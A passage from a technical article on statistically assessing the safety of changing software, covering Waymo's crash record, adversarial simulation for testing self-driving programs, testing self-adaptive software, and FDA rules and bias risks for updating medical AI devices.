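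The 271 million miles do not include a third death, in August 2026, because the data cover neither that date nor Dallas, where it happened. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. On these accounts, another driver or rider set off each of the three crashes.

The record through June 2026 therefore contains two fatal crashes, with one death in each. It could contain a third, since Waymo counts three crashes with serious injury or death. To find the upper bound on the rate, let μ be the number of fatal crashes that the fleet should expect over this distance. The chance of seeing two or fewer is

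e^(−μ) · (1 + μ + μ²/2)

If fatal crashes follow a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the probability of seeing two or fewer falls to 5% when μ is 6.3. Dividing 6.3 by the 271.3 million miles driven gives an upper bound of 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. The estimated rate, based on the two crashes observed, is 0.74 per 100 million miles.

The bound is twice Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, but that benchmark counts deaths. As Driverless Future points out, one crash can kill several people. In 2015, US traffic had 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths. The fairest comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 such vehicles over 222 billion miles on surface streets in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect Waymo's cars to have been in six fatal crashes. A fleet no safer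 than human drivers would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer, and a 15% chance of being in three or fewer.

So the data do not yet show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate claim about deaths. If no more deaths occurred, the upper bound on the death rate would fall below 1.09 per 100 million miles once the cars had driven a total of about 580 million miles. At the more than four million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in June, this would take about another year and a half. Counting the Dallas death raises the required total to about 710 million miles.

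Driverless Future objects that waiting for data on deaths is unnecessary because the rates of crashes of different severity are correlated, so a car that is much better at avoiding injuries is probably also better at avoiding deaths. Waymo's record is consistent with this. In the IIHS data, about 1.5% of human drivers' injury crashes were fatal. At that rate, two or three of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been fatal, and two were. But software may fail in ways that people do not. A flaw that showed up only at high speed, for example, could kill people while barely changing the number of minor injuries.

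### One driver, many versions

All these formulas assume that the software stays fixed, but Waymo's has changed throughout. Waymo pools the miles from every release because splitting them by release would leave too few for each one. The result describes a mixture of past versions, weighted towards recent ones because Waymo's mileage has grown quickly.

Suppose Waymo installs a new release across its whole fleet, which drives four million miles a week. After a month without a serious crash, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that the new version has fewer than 0.18 serious crashes per million miles, just below the human rate of 0.21. For fatal crashes, it would need about 136 million miles without one, which would take nearly eight months. If Waymo replaces its software more often than that, no version will drive enough miles to provide that evidence on its own.

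Cars that use the same driving system also share its mistakes. After a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta in September 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* estimates that 2,000 vehicles used the same system. No crash had occurred, so a crash rate could not have revealed the problem. But a company can repair or ground such a fleet almost at once, which Driverless Future considers a fundamental difference from ordinary defective products.

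### Starting from what the assessor already believes

Kalra and Paddock's formulas use no evidence from before the road tests. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, 2019) uses such evidence to reduce the mileage needed. Bayesian methods normally need a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly supply one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs and uses the least favourable distribution that fits them.

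Suppose that simulations, track tests and design reviews make the assessor θ sure that the death rate is at most ε, a tenth of the human rate *h*. The assessor claims nothing else. A fleet with death rate λ drives *n* miles without a death with probability e^(−λn). The least favourable distribution puts all the optimistic belief at ε, the worst rate it allows. It puts the rest just above *h*, because a fleet that is only slightly too dangerous is the likeliest of the bad ones to keep a clean record. By Bayes' rule,

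P(rate ≤ h after n clean miles) ≥ θe^(−εn) / ( θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−hn) )

Setting the right-hand side to 95% and solving for *n* gives

n = ln( 19(1 − θ)/θ ) / (h − ε)

An assessor who starts out 90% sure that a fleet is safe enough needs 76 million miles without a death to become 95% sure, little more than a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The requirement rises to 188 million miles for an assessor who starts at 75%, 300 million at 50% and 524 million at 10%. An assessor who starts at 95% needs none. A sceptic needs more than 275 million because the 95% here is the probability that this particular fleet is safe enough, whereas Kalra and Paddock's 95% is a confidence level.

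The reduction in required miles therefore comes entirely from θ, and the road test cannot show whether 90% was reasonable. The method protects against overly optimistic assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but not about θ, which may come from the company that wants to sell rides.

Deaths can also quickly erase the advantage. If an assessor began 90% sure that the cars' fatality rate was exactly a tenth of the human rate, two deaths in 271 million miles would leave them 56% sure that it is below the human rate. If the rate could be as low as a hundredth of the human rate, the least favourable prior distribution places the 90% belief at that value. Two deaths would be almost impossible at such a low rate, so the assessor's confidence that the cars are safer than humans falls to 2%. Once failures have occurred, the assessor has to set a lower limit on the plausible rate to get a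 useful answer.

That collapse would be a strange way to judge cars that caused neither crash. The earlier evidence concerns Waymo's own errors and is of little use for estimating how often a motorcyclist will run into the back of a Waymo car. An assessor could count only the deaths that the software causes, but would then need a human benchmark that counts only the deaths that drivers cause.

### Before and after release

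Kalra and Paddock claimed that developers could not drive enough miles before releasing the cars, and this part of their forecast has held up. Waymo's cars drove their 271 million driverless miles on public roads, mostly as a commercial taxi service, so those miles could not have informed the decision to start driverless operation.

That decision rested on other evidence. Waymo assembles a *safety case*, a structured argument that a release poses no unreasonable risk, and checks each candidate release against set criteria. In one supporting study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and substituted its own software for the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Engineers can run such tests before putting anyone at risk, but the tests cover only the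 situations they thought to include.

Waymo also limited the risk by starting small. In 2020, its cars drove about 74,000 miles without a driver. Even if they had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of a fatal crash that year would have been under 2%. By the end of 2024 they had driven about 50 million miles, over which human drivers would have been in roughly one fatal crash. Each stage gave Waymo evidence about the more common types of crash before it expanded enough for deaths to become likely. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as results come in.

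Waymo argues that a good record on the road also supports confidence in the process that approved the cars, and hence in the next release. Littlewood and Strigini wanted this kind of track record for programs that engineers had judged perfect, and it could eventually justify a high θ. But the record supports only Waymo's process. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to places where Waymo has not yet driven.

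## Simulated traffic made deliberately dangerous

Waymo needed hundreds of millions of miles on public roads to compare its cars with human drivers. Simulated miles are much cheaper, but in realistic traffic nearly all of them are uneventful too. Testers of ACAS X avoided this problem with importance sampling, which was manageable because they altered only two distances. But on a highway, each driver near the car makes a new decision every second, so even a run of 400 metres involves about 90 random choices.

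Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) altered only one or two of these choices per run in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. In their naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE), the other drivers behave normally until one of them is in a position to cause a crash. That driver then makes dangerous moves far more often than real drivers do, so the tester reweights the result.

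### Ordinary traffic first

The weights depend on how often real drivers make each move, so the method needs a model of ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues built theirs from two University of Michigan projects that recorded people's everyday driving. They kept only highway driving in daylight on dry roads, which left 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

Each simulated driver has 33 options: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, or stay in lane with one of 31 accelerations. The probability of each option is the share of recorded drivers who chose it in a similar situation, for example at the same speed and distance from the car ahead. Every driver draws one option per simulated second. In 20,000 kilometres of simulation, the speeds and the gaps between cars closely matched the recordings.

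The tests covered two driving programs. One follows standard formulas for keeping a distance and changing lanes, and the other learned to drive through reinforcement learning with a neural network. Each run covers 400 metres unless a crash ends it early. In ordinary simulated traffic, the formula-based program crashed about once every 513,000 miles and the learned program about once every 1.54 million, compared with about once every 479,000 for human drivers on US highways. The learned program's probability of crashing in a run is therefore about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

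### One dangerous driver at a time

For each possible move by each nearby driver, the simulator calculates

criticality = P(driver makes the move) × P(the move leads to a crash)

The second probability depends on how the tested car would react, which the tester usually doesn't know. Feng and colleagues therefore used a *surrogate*, a simple model that stands in for the car and follows the standard driving formulas. The driver whose moves have the highest total criticality becomes the adversary for that second. If no driver has a dangerous move, there is no adversary. One adversary at a time is a reasonable limit, because crashes involving one or two vehicles caused 91.5% of US traffic deaths in 2018.

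The adversary draws its move *u* from the proposal distribution

q(u) = ε · p(u) + (1 − ε) · c(u) / C

Here p(u) is the ordinary probability of the move, c(u) its criticality, C the driver's total criticality and ε the share of ordinary behaviour. The other drivers keep their ordinary probabilities. The run's weight is the product of p(u)/q(u) over every second that had an adversary.

Suppose a driver has a one in 10,000 chance of cutting in front of the car, and no other move by that driver could cause a crash. With ε at 0.5, the adversary cuts in about half the time. A run with the cut-in gets a weight of about 0.0002, and a run without it gets a weight of 2.

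To compare the two environments, Feng and colleagues ran each until the 90% interval extended 30% either side of the estimated crash rate:

| | Formula-based program | Learned program |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in ordinary traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Runs in NADE, one campaign | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Speed-up | about 500 times | about 6,000 times |
| Runs in NADE, average of ten campaigns | 114,000 to 185,000 | 2,270 to 9,400 |

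The ranges in the last row come from three values of ε. For the learned program, these averages imply a speed-up of 15,000 to 62,000 times, which is higher than the reported 6,000. The spread shows how much the length of a campaign depends on ε and on luck.

The learned program crashed in 4.6% of NADE runs, nearly 300,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. The speed-up is much smaller than that because the weights are very uneven. At 4.6%, 23,200 runs contain about 1,070 crashes, but the interval is as wide as it would be with only about 30 equally weighted crashes.

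### Why a few altered moves are enough

Altering every driver's behaviour slightly might seem gentler than giving one driver a dangerous role. The trouble is that the weights multiply. Suppose a run depends on standard normal variables, and the tester draws each with a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1 to get more extreme values. For one variable, the weight is

w(x) = 1.2 · exp(−0.153x²)

and its mean square is

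1.2² / √(2 · 1.2² − 1) = 1.050

The average weight is always 1, so a mean square of 1 would mean that all the weights were equal. As a rule of thumb, the effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the mean squared weight. Altering one variable therefore costs about 5% of the runs, which is hardly noticeable. With independent variables, though, the tester has to raise 1.050 to the power of the number of variables:

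| Altered variables | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size of a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 952,000 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 613,000 |
| 100 | 134 | 7,400 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10²¹ | practically one |

With 1,000 variables, one run usually has a much larger weight than all the others, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that run.

Feng and colleagues use a more general version of this argument. If P is the failure probability, the variance of one weighted result is at least

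P² · (e^D − 1)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal distribution is from the ideal one that contains only failures. Each altered variable adds its own mismatch to D, so the variance can grow exponentially with the number of altered variables. If the tester alters only the critical moves, only their mismatch counts towards D.

The variance then has a second term, which measures how much a crash still depends on the moves the tester left unchanged. This term is small if the altered moves largely determine whether a crash happens. If the altered moves hardly matter, the second term dominates and importance sampling helps little.

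### Learned adversaries and a real car

The 2021 method estimates danger by combining simple situations, such as one car following another. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, instead trained neural networks to choose the adversary's moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost every second of driving is uneventful, so the team removed the uneventful stretches from the training data and joined the dangerous moments together. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, gives a driver running a red light as an example of a moment worth keeping. The reported speed-up over ordinary simulated traffic was 1,000 to 100,000 times.

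The 2023 trials also put a real car on two test tracks, one laid out as a highway and the other, at Mcity, as city streets. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving program, and had to respond to surrounding traffic that was entirely virtual, so the team could cause collisions without damaging anything. Michigan Engineering (2023) shows a person in the driver's seat with the simulation running alongside. The steering, brakes and road surface were real, but with virtual traffic the team could not test whether the car's cameras would detect a real vehicle.

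More recent methods generate entire failures rather than one dangerous move at a time. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, are neural networks that turn random noise into a realistic sample in many small steps. In the paper's simulation, a car crosses a junction while another vehicle approaches. The car measures the other vehicle's relative position and speed 23 times, with four random errors each time, so a run has 92 random errors.

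The diffusion model learns which sequences of errors end in a collision. In each round, it generates sequences, the simulator runs them, and the model trains on the 10% that came closest to a collision. Collisions with a vehicle from the same road as the car were the rarest. Training the model for this case took about 16 hours on a single graphics card. Ordinary simulation needed 707 million runs to produce 1,028 such collisions. These runs, together with those for three easier cases, took three weeks on a computer cluster.

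Like the search for ACAS X failures, this method does not give a failure rate. To calculate one, the tester needs the probability density q(x) of each generated sequence, which is hard to compute because a diffusion model can reach the same sequence by countless different paths. Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the true variety of collisions their model covered, but their reference was the set of collisions from the three-week campaign, which a tester with a much safer car would not have.

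### A crash that nobody predicted

NADE's estimate is correct on average over many campaigns because ε keeps every ordinary move possible. The estimate from a single campaign can still be badly wrong if the surrogate lacks one of the real car's faults.

Suppose the learned program sometimes brakes for no reason when a lorry overtakes, the car behind runs into it, and these crashes happen as often as all its other crashes together, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ times per run. The surrogate does not brake for lorries, so the simulator treats overtaking lorries as harmless and does not make them more common. The chance of seeing at least one such crash in 23,200 runs is about 0.4%.

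In the other 99.6% of campaigns, the tester reports a failure probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, give or take 30%, when the true value is twice as high. More runs of this size would narrow the interval around the same wrong figure. If the crash occurs in a run without an adversary, it has a weight of 1 and the estimate jumps to about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than a hundred times too high. These errors cancel out over thousands of campaigns, but a regulator would normally see only one.

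Feng and colleagues checked for this problem by sorting the learned program's crashes into five types, such as rear-end collisions and sideswipes. The weighted rate of each type matched the rate in ordinary simulation to within the 30% precision. This check is good evidence for their experiment, but it required the millions of ordinary runs that the method is meant to replace.

### Running the same test twice

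Weng and colleagues ran the published NADE code in pairs of independent trials. Each trial continued until its 95% interval extended no more than 3% either side of the estimate. The two trials in a pair gave risk estimates that differed by more than such narrow intervals would suggest. The longest trial took about seven and a half times as many runs as the average one.

Uneven weights are a likely cause. The tester calculates the interval from the weights seen so far, so a trial can stop with an interval that is too narrow, just before a heavily weighted crash would have widened it.

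Weng and colleagues then added the rounding method they had used for the G1, along with its stopping rule. They required an error of at most 3 × 10⁻⁹ before rounding, with 99% confidence. Five of 100 pairs disagreed, within the 10% they had allowed. The longest modified trial used about 1/600 as many runs as the longest original trial, and 1/80 as many as the average original trial.

Rounding should improve agreement, but the saving is surprising. The original rule stops when 1.96 standard errors are below about 5 × 10⁻⁹, while the modified rule requires at least 3.26 standard errors to be below 3 × 10⁻⁹. If the variance is the same, the modified rule needs nearly eight times as many runs.

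### The squared range

The modified rule relies on the empirical Bernstein inequality, which adds a term for the range of possible results to one for the observed variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved it for independent results between 0 and 1. For results between 0 and some other limit R, the tester divides every result by R, applies the inequality and multiplies the bound by R. With *n* runs and confidence 1 − δ, the range term is then

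7R · ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

Weng and colleagues cite this theorem but print R² instead of R. R has the same units as the error limit, so squaring it cannot be right. The printed rule was too strict for the G1, but for NADE they set R to 10⁻⁴, and squaring that makes the term 10,000 times smaller.

As with the G1, this term alone sets a minimum number of runs:

| Range used in the rule | Minimum runs |
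|---|---|
| R = 10⁻⁴, squared as printed | 43 |
| R = 10⁻⁴, as Maurer and Pontil's theorem requires | 412,000 |
| R = 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, the largest value observed | 1,400 |
| R = 1, to allow for a crash without an adversary | 4.1 billion |

Even 412,000 is slightly too low. Maurer and Pontil bound the error in only one direction, and covering both raises the figure to about 466,000. Their theorem also assumes that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance, whereas a stopping rule checks the results repeatedly.

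The correction probably eliminates the saving. Weng and colleagues say their longest modified trial took about a millionth as many runs as ordinary simulation. If they are comparing it with the 141 million runs for the learned program, that trial took about 140 runs and the original trials averaged about 11,000. The corrected minimum would then be more than 35 times the original average.

The inequality requires R to be a limit that no future result can exceed. Using the largest observed value as R would allow up to eight times fewer runs, but it doesn't meet this requirement because an unpredicted crash could have a weight of 1. Covering that possibility would take more runs than ordinary simulation.

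Feng and colleagues' cluster of 500 processor cores completed 114,000 simulated runs in a little over three minutes, so it would need about 12 minutes for 412,000. On a test track, 412,000 runs would amount to 165,000 kilometres of driving. That distance undermines Weng and colleagues' suggestion that the number of tests is now nearly comparable to today's trials of real vehicles. Their example is the European safety programme Euro NCAP, whose protocol for automatic braking has 134 scenarios.

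The modified estimates look more accurate than the corrected guarantee implies, since all were within about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of a reference value from ordinary simulation. However, they would also agree with each other if every trial missed the same rare, heavily weighted crashes. The reference may be too imprecise to reveal such an error, because 141 million ordinary runs determine the risk only to within about 5 × 10⁻⁸. A rerun with the corrected rule would help settle whether the estimates are as accurate as they look.

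### From the simulator to the road

All these intervals describe crashes in simulated traffic. As He and colleagues point out, differences between the simulator and reality can make a car look safer than it is, and running more simulations does not reduce these differences.

Some of these differences are easy to find in NADE's traffic model, which contains no rain, darkness or pedestrians. Drivers choose their moves independently of each other, and every lane change takes exactly one second. No driver brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, although most cars can brake about twice as hard on a dry road. A full emergency stop by the car ahead therefore has zero probability in the model. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the stop's weight would also be zero.

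Other errors are harder to detect. The comparison over 20,000 kilometres covered everyday speeds and gaps, not the rare moves that lead to crashes. Suppose that every kind of crash is at most *k* times more common on the road than in the simulator, and at most *k* times less common. Then

simulated rate / k ≤ real rate ≤ k × simulated rate

If *k* is 2, a simulated rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per run is consistent with a road rate anywhere from 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, however narrow the sampling interval is. He and colleagues suggest estimating such ratios from real data and concentrating on the scenarios where the gap is largest. The track trials help with a different part of the problem by replacing the simulated car with a real one, but the traffic around it still comes from the model.

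Counting crashes on the road is the most direct check. To confirm a rate of one crash per 1.54 million miles to within 30%, at 90% confidence, a developer needs to record about 30 crashes, which takes about 46 million miles of driving. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about 12 weeks, but a developer with a few test cars cannot. With faster simulation, developers can practically repeat the simulated part after every update, but each new road check would take another 46 million miles.

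## Systems that change: self-adaptive software and updated medical devices

Developers must repeat tests after an update, but software can also change without one. A *self-adaptive* program adjusts its behaviour while it runs, according to a fixed rule. What it has learned so far varies between runs, as weather or traffic does, and a tester can sample this variation by running the program many times from a fresh start. If the developer changes the rule, results from the earlier runs no longer apply.

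### A care service that learns which providers to trust

*Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* (Mandrioli and Maggio, 2021) tests a simulated service for elderly people with chronic diseases. Sensors report a patient's condition, and an analysis program decides whether to do nothing, change the dose of a drug or send an ambulance. Several providers can carry out each step, and any of them can fail, so the service keeps a weight between 1 and 1,000 for each provider. It adds 50 after a success, subtracts 50 after a failure, and distributes requests in proportion to the weights.

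In each run, the simulator randomly varied the number and type of requests and how available and reliable the providers were. The score was the average number of attempts needed to complete a request, so a perfect service would score 1.

The runs are independent only if the weights return to their starting values before each run. Otherwise, a period of poor performance by one provider could affect several runs in a row. For tests on a service in real use, Mandrioli and Maggio suggest leaving a delay between runs. Tests that start afresh may also not show how a service behaves after it has been adapting for a year.

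### An average, a tail and a worst run

Mandrioli and Maggio analysed the same 500 runs in three ways. Monte Carlo estimation gave an average of about 1.45 attempts, and 25 runs were enough to get close to it. They object that a tester cannot say in general how close, because the usual error formula relies on a normal approximation that may need more runs to be accurate. Hoeffding's inequality does not help, because it requires an upper limit on the score and the number of attempts has none.

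*Extreme value theory*, which researchers also use to study earthquakes and financial losses, describes the tail of a distribution. Under fairly general conditions, the most extreme values follow one of a small family of curves, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The tester picks a threshold τ, fits a curve to the scores above it and calculates the chance of exceeding some higher limit *b*:

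P(score > b) = P(score > τ) × P(score > b, given that score > τ)

The share of runs above τ gives the first factor, and the fitted curve gives the second. The tester can then estimate the chance of scores well beyond any observed, but the estimate depends on τ. When Mandrioli and Maggio fitted the curve to the 100 highest scores, the estimated chance of a run averaging more than 1.9 attempts was 0.92%. With the 25 highest, it was 0.37%. Using more scores brings in some that are not extreme, while using fewer makes the fit less stable. The theory gives no rule for choosing the number, so two laboratories could get estimates that differ by a factor of 2.5 from the same data.

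*Scenario theory* comes from control engineering, where a designer may need a setting that works under infinitely many conditions. The designer draws *n* conditions at random and finds the best setting that works for all of them. The theory then limits how often that setting will fail under new conditions. Mandrioli and Maggio apply it to the lowest limit that no run exceeds, which is simply the worst score so far. The result is the worst-of-*n* bound again:

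(1 − ε)ⁿ = β

where ε is the share of future runs that may be worse and 1 − β is the confidence level.

The worst of the 500 runs averaged 2.081 attempts per request. With ε at 2%, β is 0.00004, so at least 98% of runs should average no more than 2.081 attempts per request, with 99.996% confidence. Half as many runs would still give 99.4% confidence. But the bound applies to averages over many requests, so a single call for an ambulance could take far more than 2.081 attempts.

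The bound is 44% higher than the average and takes more runs to establish, because every run helps estimate the average but only the worst run sets the bound. The others add evidence that worse runs are rare. After 25 runs, the tester could be 95% confident only that at least 89% of future runs would score no worse than the worst so far. Raising that share to 98% takes 149 runs, and raising it to 99% takes 299.

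A single run can also raise the bound sharply. After 225 runs the worst score was 1.848, and run 226 raised it to 2.081. This is consistent with the earlier bound, which allowed for 2% of runs to be worse. But if a standard had set the limit at two attempts, a laboratory would have passed the service after 225 runs and failed it after 226.

### Four ways to compress a video

The second experiment used real software, a video encoder that adjusts its settings after every frame. It tries to keep each frame below a target size while preserving at least 0.9 of its similarity to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mandrioli and Maggio ran four adaptation strategies on 160 sports videos from YouTube:

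- Random picks its settings by chance and serves as a baseline.
- Predictive uses a mathematical model of the encoder to choose the next settings.
- Integral moves each setting up or down by a fixed step, depending on the last error.
- Greedy uses the best settings found so far 80% of the time and tries random ones otherwise.

The errors below are averages over a whole video. Quality error is the shortfall in similarity, and size error is the number of excess bytes per frame.

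| Strategy | Average quality error | Worst quality error | Average size error | Worst size error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.071 | 0.325 | 8,806 | 82,488 |
| Predictive | 0.144 | 0.457 | 492 | 8,718 |
| Integral | 0.032 | 0.169 | 126,373 | 992,342 |
| Greedy | 0.014 | 0.178 | 1,885 | 35,191 |

With 160 videos, each worst error is a bound for at least 97% of similar videos, at 99.2% confidence. (The paper also offers 99% of videos at 96% confidence, but the formula gives only 80% for that.) Mandrioli and Maggio state Greedy's quality and size bounds together at the same confidence. This is too optimistic, because one video may break the first limit and another the second. For two limits, scenario theory gives

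β = (1 − ε)ⁿ + nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹

so the confidence that 97% of videos satisfy both is 95.5%.

Integral and Greedy have almost equal worst errors on quality, so it is hard to rank them that way. Under extreme value theory, Greedy looks better if the tester fits the curve to the highest 30% of errors, and Integral looks better if the tester uses the highest 10%. Greedy also has the better average, although Mandrioli and Maggio say that this does not formally settle which is better. That seems too cautious. The figures they label as variances make sense only as standard errors, and the gap between the two averages is almost four times the sum of their standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

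However, a strict guarantee for the average would require many more videos. With 160, Hoeffding's inequality gives the average quality error only to within 0.097, which is seven times Greedy's average. Estimating an average therefore takes fewer samples than establishing a bound only if the tester accepts the normal approximation.

The choice of videos also affects the worst error found. Mandrioli and Maggio imagine an operator who tests the encoder on several resolutions, both above and below 1080p, and later adds 1080p cameras. The tests could miss larger errors on the new cameras, even though 1080p lies within the tested range. Without the 1080p videos, Greedy's worst size error would have been 25,153 bytes instead of 35,191.

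### What the maker of a medical device commits to

If the developer of the care service changed the step in its weights from 50 to 100, the 500 runs would no longer count. Medical software has the same problem whenever its maker retrains it. A program that detects disease in scans can improve as it trains on more of them, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only "locked" algorithms and required a new application for significant changes.

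Since December 2022, US law has allowed an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future updates in the original application and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, can release them without applying again. The guidance in force is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It asks for three parts, which the 2024 edition of the same FDA guidance sets out in detail:

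- a description of each planned change, specific enough to test;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, both separately and together.

The protocol covers how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release it. The maker chooses the pass criteria and statistical tests in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. In testing, the maker compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If an update misses its criteria and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release the update.

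In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a set margin of the original device's. An update that achieves this needs no new application. In another scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new application to advertise that ability because the plan contains no test for it.

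The FDA therefore approves a test before anyone has run it. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan would generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device. The agency has authorised plans through all three of its main approval routes, according to Healthcare Dive. Other countries may follow, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

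### The price of one update

The FDA asks makers how they will determine the sample size but does not prescribe one. Suppose a program detects 90% of cases of a disease, and its maker wants to show that an update has not lost two percentage points or more. If the maker tests the two versions on separate groups of patients, each group needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / d²

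diseased cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the true sensitivities and *d* is the margin of 0.02. As in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly approving an update at the limit, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of approving a good one. If both versions really detect 90%, this comes to about 2,800 cases per version. Turning the test around, to detect a real fall from 90% to 88% with the same error rates, takes about 3,000.

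Only patients with the disease count towards these totals. If one scan in a hundred shows the disease, the maker needs about 280,000 scans to find 2,800 cases. Monthly updates, each tested on a new group of patients, would need more than 33,000 cases a year.

Software has a big advantage over drugs here because both versions can analyse the same scan, so only the cases on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 4% of diseased cases, about 620 cases are enough.

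Repeated testing adds a second cost. If a maker submits twelve updates in a year, each of which has lost exactly two points, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

assuming independent tests. Few makers would submit twelve bad updates, so this is the upper end of the risk. Keeping it to 5% for the whole year means allowing each test an error rate of only 0.43%, which raises the requirement from 2,800 to about 5,400 cases per version.

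Losses smaller than the two-point margin can add up even if every test result is correct. Suppose each proposed update lowers sensitivity by one point compared with the current version. With 2,800 cases per version, each update passes about a third of the time. After twelve proposals, about four have passed and sensitivity has fallen from 90% to roughly 86%.

### Bio-creep

Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for software. In their tests, an update was acceptable if it was at most five points worse on sensitivity and on specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears), and better on at least one of the two. They compared six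 policies:

- Fixed keeps the original version forever.
- Blind approves everything.
- Baseline compares each update only with the original.
- Reset compares each update only with the last approved version.
- BAC ("bad approval count") compares each update with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") does the same but allows more risk after proven improvements.

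BAC requires the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 periods to stay below 0.2. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test falls outside the window. Under BABR, a manufacturer also earns allowance by showing that a new version is better than an earlier benchmark.

In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Each proposal was therefore acceptable compared with the one before, but every two consecutive proposals together lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternately declined and improved. The table gives the average sensitivity at the end of 50 repetitions.

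| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Blind | no better than guessing | 0.711 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 |

Reset did worse than every other tested policy except Blind in the first simulation, but had the best result in the second. BAC and BABR came close to the best result in both. This is a good reason to prefer one of them, because a regulator has to choose a policy without knowing what the maker will submit.

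Their caution delays good updates, so patients would spend longer with weaker versions. When every proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures, all the policies that allowed updates ended at a sensitivity of about 0.80. But averaged over the whole simulation, sensitivity was 0.753 under BAC, 0.771 under Reset and 0.790 under Blind.

The FDA's comparison with both the original and the latest version would stop the steady decline in the first simulation, but it would protect improvements less. If sensitivity rose from 90% to 95%, later updates could lose those five points in small steps without falling below the original.

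### Using the same test set again

All these calculations assume new test data for every update, and Feng, Emerson and Simon test each update only on data collected after the maker proposes it. Makers have a strong incentive to reuse an old test set, because experts have to label every case in a new one. But the maker can learn something about the test set from every published score and use it in designing the next version.

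An extreme example shows how much a score can reveal. Suppose a test set has 1,000 scans, and a maker submits 100 programs that guess at random and sees only their scores, not the scans or the correct answers. By luck, about half of the programs score above 50%. The maker reverses the answers of the others, so that all 100 are now slightly better than chance on these scans, and combines them by majority vote. The combined program scores about 60% on the test set, more than six standard errors above chance, but 50% on any new scans.

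A developer who keeps whichever version scores best on the same test cases gradually fits the software to those cases, even without intending to cheat. The error formulas assume that the test cases had no influence on the version under test, which is no longer true after the first round of selection. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this bias.

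One solution is for an independent laboratory to keep the test set secret and tell the maker only whether each update passed. Because each result is either pass or fail, the maker's choices over twelve updates can lead to at most 4,095 different versions. The laboratory can make Hoeffding's inequality hold for all of them at once by replacing ln(2/0.05) with ln(2 × 4,095/0.05). This takes about 3.3 times as many cases as a single test. Using a new test set for each of the twelve updates, with the same overall guarantee, would take about 20 times as many cases as a single test.

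Even a secret test set becomes outdated as patients and equipment change. It also cannot test an update that uses a new measurement, such as an extra blood marker, if nobody recorded that measurement for the old cases.

### Models that keep learning

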